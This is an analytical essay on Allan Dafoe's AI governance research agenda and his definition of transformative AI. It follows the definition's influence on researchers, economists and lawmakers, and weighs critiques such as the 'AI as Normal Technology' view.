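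In the "AI ecology" perspective, many different AI systems coexist, and some resemble services or corporations more than agents. Dafoe's examples are Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which evolved machine agents displace humans economically, and Eric Drexler's work on superhuman but narrow AI services. In the third perspective, AI is a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity, so even mundane AI could change military power, inequality and the cost of repression. These two perspectives spread the risk over many more scenarios. They also give more reason to work with social scientists and policymakers, because existing institutions are more likely to shape what happens.

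Dafoe argues that the perspectives are compatible. Someone who worries mainly about superintelligence still needs to understand the economy and the international politics in which it would appear. He also describes "existential risk factors", which indirectly raise the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. Reducing tension between great powers might lower that risk more than some work on AI systems themselves, just as policies against smoking can prevent more cancer deaths than investments in chemotherapy.

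This shows that a person can take all three perspectives seriously without contradiction, but work on each still competes for money and researchers. Dafoe recommends a broad portfolio and admits that this makes it harder to set priorities, because many more subjects become worth considering.

In his 2022 chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe describes the concept of transformative AI as "broadening the focus" from misaligned superintelligence. He then replaces the three perspectives with three lenses:

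- As a **general purpose technology**, AI increases total wealth but also disrupts the social and political arrangements that depended on older methods.
- As an **information technology**, AI tends to favour a few large firms. It can also centralise control, much as the telegraph reduced the independence of ambassadors.
- As an **intelligence technology**, AI improves the ability to solve cognitive problems. Markets, bureaucracies and military staffs also do this, and they too can escape the control of the people they are meant to serve.

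The lenses are easier to combine than the perspectives, which describe different futures, because a single AI system can have all the properties the lenses describe at once. The intelligence lens also connects superintelligence to an older problem of control. A ruler who depends on a better-informed adviser already has this problem, and it becomes much harder if the adviser is also vastly more intelligent. Dafoe considers this lens the least developed of the three, but thinks it arguably reveals AI's most important effects.

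### Objections from both sides

People who consider misaligned superintelligence by far the gravest risk have reason to object to a concept as broad as transformative AI. Toby Ord, whose estimates Dafoe cites, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. If these figures are roughly right, a safety researcher who switches to nuclear stability may be moving to a much smaller problem. The problems covered by the concept also require expertise that overlaps only partly. For example, knowing how welfare states respond to unemployment is little help in overseeing a secret project to build superintelligence.

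Risk factors are a partial answer to this objection, since a nuclear crisis could also lead to a reckless AI race. But almost any social problem might affect existential risk indirectly. To justify spending on one of them, someone has to estimate how large the effect is, and Dafoe's essay does not provide such estimates.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and reject scenarios of very fast progress towards superintelligence. They argue that AI affects society only when people deploy it, and that products, habits, organisations and laws take time to change. In their view, better algorithms cannot remove these obstacles, so they do not expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence. In slides about the work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

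Narayanan and Kapoor's position is close to Dafoe's view of AI as a general purpose technology, but they think it is hard to find a middle ground between their position and the expectation of imminent superintelligence. They warn that mixing the two may lead to inconsistent beliefs. This directly challenges Dafoe's claim of compatibility. I would distinguish between forecasts and preparations.

A government that is unsure which of two incompatible forecasts to believe can prepare for both, but some preparations conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become resilient enough to absorb unexpected harms, while Bostrom and colleagues consider giving one actor enough power to stabilise the world.

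Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about deployment also does not cover one of Dafoe's dangers. Governments could start an arms race because they believe that AI has great military potential, before anyone has deployed the systems they fear. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Dafoe about persuasion, which he lists as a potentially transformative capability. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

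Other critics question the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word is wrong if the view allows for something like AGI within a few decades. Dafoe's term "transformative" avoids this problem because it describes the size of the change without specifying its speed.

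### How the agenda's guesses have held up

Dafoe's clearest mistake about the order of capabilities was expecting that personal AI advisers would probably come relatively late. He thought they could help citizens take part in politics, but that they seemed to require something close to AGI. Chatbots that could discuss politics, law and medicine became mass products within five years. They often made mistakes, but they were far more general than the systems he expected to come first.

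Dafoe's definition of AGI requires broad reasoning but not the ability of a human adult, so the leading models of late 2026 probably qualify. If so, his doubt about AGI arriving early was largely misplaced. He was right to expect major effects on hacking, and in 2017 he had already identified cybersecurity as an area to watch. But the models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network in 2026 were general models. Surveillance fits the order he expected better, since governments were already using narrower AI for it when he wrote the 2020 essay.

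Dafoe's doubt about whether abilities come as a bundle has held up better, because AI abilities remain uneven. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed most of its freelance projects. Training on huge amounts of text did produce many abilities together, and Dafoe had named the internet as a possible data overhang.

Progress has been fast but spread over several years, not concentrated in a single explosive moment. In *Import AI 455*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, Clark (2026) lists the length of tasks that AI could complete with about a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by May 2026, a roughly 1,400-fold increase in four years.

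It is still unclear whether AI research will now speed itself up enough to produce superintelligence. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

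AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents had to make the research decisions themselves. In each, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected the agents' results.

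These results are compatible because METR measured the pace of a company in which people and AI work together, while the case studies left the main research decisions to AI. AI can save researchers much time on code and experiments before it can choose a good idea. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

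The important number for Dafoe's agenda is still the multiple from one generation of AI to the next. A doubling of speed is strong evidence that AI now contributes to its own development, but an intelligence explosion would require the gains to keep growing even as people run into limits on computing power, experiments and new ideas. If the gains do keep growing, researchers will have much less time to use what they learn about the order of capabilities.

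## How far did the definition shape the field of AI governance?

Dafoe's agenda helped build the field of AI governance, but its definition of transformative AI spread much less than the rest of the document. There is good evidence that researchers organised around the agenda and the Oxford centre behind it, and some evidence that the agenda's broad view of AI risk widened what they studied. Very few seem to have adopted the definition's exact wording, "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power".

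### The Center and its people

The Center for the Governance of AI left Oxford University in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. Its original home, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising.

Dafoe left for DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he had been informally advising two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he could do more from inside the company. He became its director of frontier safety and governance. His team tests models for dangerous capabilities, forecasts when they will arrive, and advises on norms and regulation. Its work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's approach to managing extreme risks from its most capable models.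 Dafoe's job is now to help a leading laboratory prepare for the kind of rapid advance he asked readers to imagine in his agenda.

Others took similar routes. Jade Leung, who worked closely with Dafoe at the Center, joined OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Dafoe also mentions Markus Anderljung, Robert Trager, Miles Brundage and the economist Anton Korinek. He credits Ben Garfinkel, who ran the Center after him, with much of its later growth.

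This is a founder's list of successful colleagues, and some of them would probably have reached influential jobs anyway. But it is the right kind of evidence by Dafoe's own standard. In 2020 he estimated that roughly 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than its findings. Under what he called the "product model", a funder pays for the answer to a specific question, as with research on a COVID-19 vaccine. Under the "field-building model", most of the value comes from researchers gaining expertise and credibility, junior people getting training and jobs, and specialists from different subjects getting to know one another.

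Dafoe concluded that a detailed plan for controlling AI, written many years ahead, would almost certainly fail, but that people who had tried to write one would be better prepared when the time came. His main example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see the danger of an arms race. Yet the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on technical details, espionage, domestic politics and the personalities of a few officials, none of which anyone could have planned for in 1913. Dafoe still advised most researchers to concentrate on good research, because that is how they gain expertise and a reputation.

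The 80% figure is a personal guess by the director of a centre that relied on donors and had an interest in broad measures of success. It is also hard to disprove, since a paper with no other use may still have trained its author. If the figure is roughly right, though, the number of people who adopted a definition is a poor measure of whether the agenda succeeded.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who reviewed the field's literature in 2023, has dated its development from Dafoe's agenda. He has also described the field as a small pool of researchers at a handful of institutions, many of whom did not know about each other's work. So the agenda gave the field a starting point but not an agreed plan. In *Advanced AI Governance*, one of his two reviews, Maas writes that research agendas and syllabi increasingly structure the field. Dafoe's agenda was by then one of several.

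### Did the broad concept widen what people studied?

The best evidence that the definition shaped the field is the agenda's idea of "systemic" risk, because both the idea and its later name can be traced from Dafoe and his collaborators into the wider literature. Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot wrote about it in 2019 as "structural risk". Maas later used the distinction between structural, misuse and accident risks as an example of research that looks at AI's effects on society instead of its technical design.

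Research on public opinion is also easy to trace, because Dafoe did some of the early work himself. His survey of American adults with Baobao Zhang came out soon after the agenda, and *Advanced AI Governance* lists perceptions of AI and trust in its developers as an established line of research. The same review covers proposals for bilateral and multilateral agreements on AI, which raise the question of verification, or how one country could check that another was keeping its promises. Arms-control experts had worked on verification for decades, so Dafoe's contribution was to urge people who studied AI to work on it too.

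Economists have made the most prominent use of the term "transformative AI". Dafoe had asked how AI would affect inequality and labour's share of income. In their draft of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) proposed tracking both, along with income gaps between countries. They also asked how AI might concentrate economic power, shift political power and change relations between states. Almost all of these topics would fit in Dafoe's agenda.

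Their definition, however, came from Karnofsky. They credited him with the comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and added that the transition would take much less time, a condition that his 2016 definition does not contain. They also doubted that any single indicator would mark a sharp boundary. A threshold such as 80% of human tasks is hard to apply because the list of tasks keeps changing. They estimated that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800.

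A later version, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), sorts the questions into nine "Grand Challenges", including income distribution, decision-making power and human well-being. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), this version does have a threshold. AI is transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. Statisticians could check this, at least roughly, but it covers only one of Dafoe's three dimensions. AI that kept a dictator in power would not count unless it also met the productivity threshold.

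The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, used another description in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, for a conference in September 2025. They borrow the phrase "country of geniuses" in a data centre from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They take this to mean millions of systems that match or exceed the best human minds in almost every field and work 10 to 100 times faster. They don't name Dafoe or Karnofsky.

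Yet the chapters they introduce address several of Dafoe's concerns. Dafoe expected labour's share of income to keep shrinking, and Restrepo models an economy in which it approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments could raise money once wages were too small a part of the economy to tax. Chad Jones estimates that, in his baseline case, it would be worth spending around 16% of GDP a year to reduce existential risk from AI.

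These economists changed their definition twice in about a year while their questions stayed much the same, so the definition cannot do much to determine what they study. They probably didn't need Dafoe to find the questions, either. Economists held a large conference on AI in 2017, before the agenda came out, and labour's share of income is an old subject in economics. It is more plausible that Dafoe influenced their less usual topics, such as political power and AI safety. Any influence probably came through people, since Korinek listed the Center as one of his affiliations on the 2024 draft. That would fit Dafoe's view of how research has its effects.

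### Which definition do researchers use?

Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" two years before Dafoe did, and his organisation funded the Center and other work on AI risk. Researchers could easily have learned the term from their funder without reading the agenda, so its popularity is not in itself evidence of Dafoe's influence. To show that they took it from Dafoe, one would need to find his threshold or his three nouns in their work.

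These are hard to find. Maas's other review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. He sorts the terms into four groups, according to whether they describe:

- the form of the system, as "artificial general intelligence" does
- the route by which developers might build it, such as copying a human brain in software
- its effects on society
- particular capabilities that could be dangerous

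"Transformative AI" is one of the terms that describe AI's effects on society, alongside "general-purpose technology" and "radically transformative AI". Maas thinks such terms suit people who study these effects, partly because they encourage comparison with earlier technologies. But he finds many of them obscure outside academic debate, and he does not recommend a single term for everyone.

Maas's working definition of transformative AI for his own research was AI with "extreme and practically irreversible effects on the long-term trajectory of society", including disruption on the scale of the industrial revolution and potential existential risks. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had also proposed irreversibility as a condition, and the comparison with the industrial revolution comes from Karnofsky. Maas's definition doesn't mention welfare, wealth or power, the terms Dafoe used.

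Dafoe did not promote his own definition either. His 2022 handbook chapter cites Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone for the concept of transformative AI, then quotes Karnofsky's definition alongside his own as two that people sometimes use. Others use the term without defining it. *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance*, a 2025 forum post that draws on about 50 sources of policy recommendations, treats "TAI governance" as the name of the field and does not specify how large a change would count as transformative. Some readers thought the Center had adopted Karnofsky's definition, as the AI Alignment Forum's mistaken entry shows.

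Dafoe's definition of AI governance seems to have lasted better. He defines the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. Maas's definition of "advanced AI governance" is longer and more legal, but it too ends with helping the world to "navigate the transition". Maas also states that a work can belong to the field without using the term "transformative AI".

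### The terms that reached law and policy

Lawmakers and officials have mostly chosen terms that describe AI systems instead of their effects on society. The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI", and the British government focused its 2023 AI Safety Summit on "frontier AI". The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. A developer can estimate how many operations it will use before training starts.

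"Frontier AI" has a less settled meaning. Maas found that people use it in three ways: for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, for models that match or exceed the best existing ones, and for models with specific dangerous capabilities. Under the second definition, a dangerous model could leave the category once better models exist. Still, the word has caught on. Dafoe, who has "frontier" in his job title, told 80,000 Hours that it was almost a term of art for large general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini.

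The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to "advanced AI". Dafoe used the same phrase in 2018, but it is too common to show that anyone borrowed it from him. Then, on 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that this order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The main federal definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which includes some quite simple software.

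An agency following Trump's order to call AI "Super Intelligence" might use the term for a spam filter, although Dafoe reserved it for AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still saying "AI".

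### Why an impact is hard to write into a statute

A law has to let people work out in advance whether it applies to them. Maas cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who wants legal definitions of AI to cover neither too much nor too little and to be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others add that a developer should be able to tell whether a model falls under the law before releasing it, and ideally before building it. Maas thinks terms that describe societal impact do badly here, because often nobody can apply them until the models have spread through the economy.

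Dafoe's phrase "could lead to" avoids waiting for AI's effects but requires predicting them. If a law required a licence for any AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, a company would have to predict how its customers, its competitors and foreign governments would respond to a new model. A court might later have to decide whether that prediction had been reasonable. Structural risks would be the hardest to handle, because no test of the model alone could reveal them. The word "transformative" could also be read very broadly, because courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning and businesses use the word for almost any new product.

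Measurable definitions go wrong too. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially defined by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update it six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them into orbit. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases like these, where the law regulates a stand-in for the danger that turns out to be a poor match or becomes one later.

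A limit on training computation could fail in the same way if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less computing power. Legislators could therefore use a definition like Dafoe's to state a law's purpose, and a measurable threshold to decide which companies have duties. Officials could then use the definition to judge when the threshold needed to change.

### Does a focus on extreme risk crowd out present harms?

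Some researchers in AI ethics complain that talk of extreme risks draws money, talent and political attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs, loans and prison sentences. The agenda is open to this complaint because Dafoe restricted it to extreme risks. Even his relatively broad definition leaves out much of what concerns these critics. A lending algorithm that wrongly rejects thousands of people does serious harm, but few people would call that a radical change in welfare.

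Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the usual division between "near-term" and "long-term" research is misleading because it combines several separate questions, including how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are and how extreme they might be. Surveillance by authoritarian governments, for example, does not fit clearly into either category, because it uses existing technology and is already happening but could have extreme results.

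Dafoe cites their paper in his 2022 chapter and says the conflict is often misplaced, because work on different kinds of risk overlaps considerably. He recommends "scalable governance", meaning solutions to pressing problems that will also help with extreme ones later. He compares this to AI safety's shift from thought experiments about superintelligence towards experiments on existing systems.

The reply works best where the same institution can deal with both kinds of harm. A regulator with the power and expertise to inspect a company's model for racial bias is better placed to inspect it for dangerous cyber capabilities. The reply works less well for budgets, since a grant for research on nuclear stability doesn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. Dafoe shows that the work can overlap, but the complaint is partly about how funding and attention have shifted, and he gives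 no figures on that.

Dafoe's lower threshold helps his case somewhat, because it leaves more room in the field for people who already study problems such as job losses and inequality.
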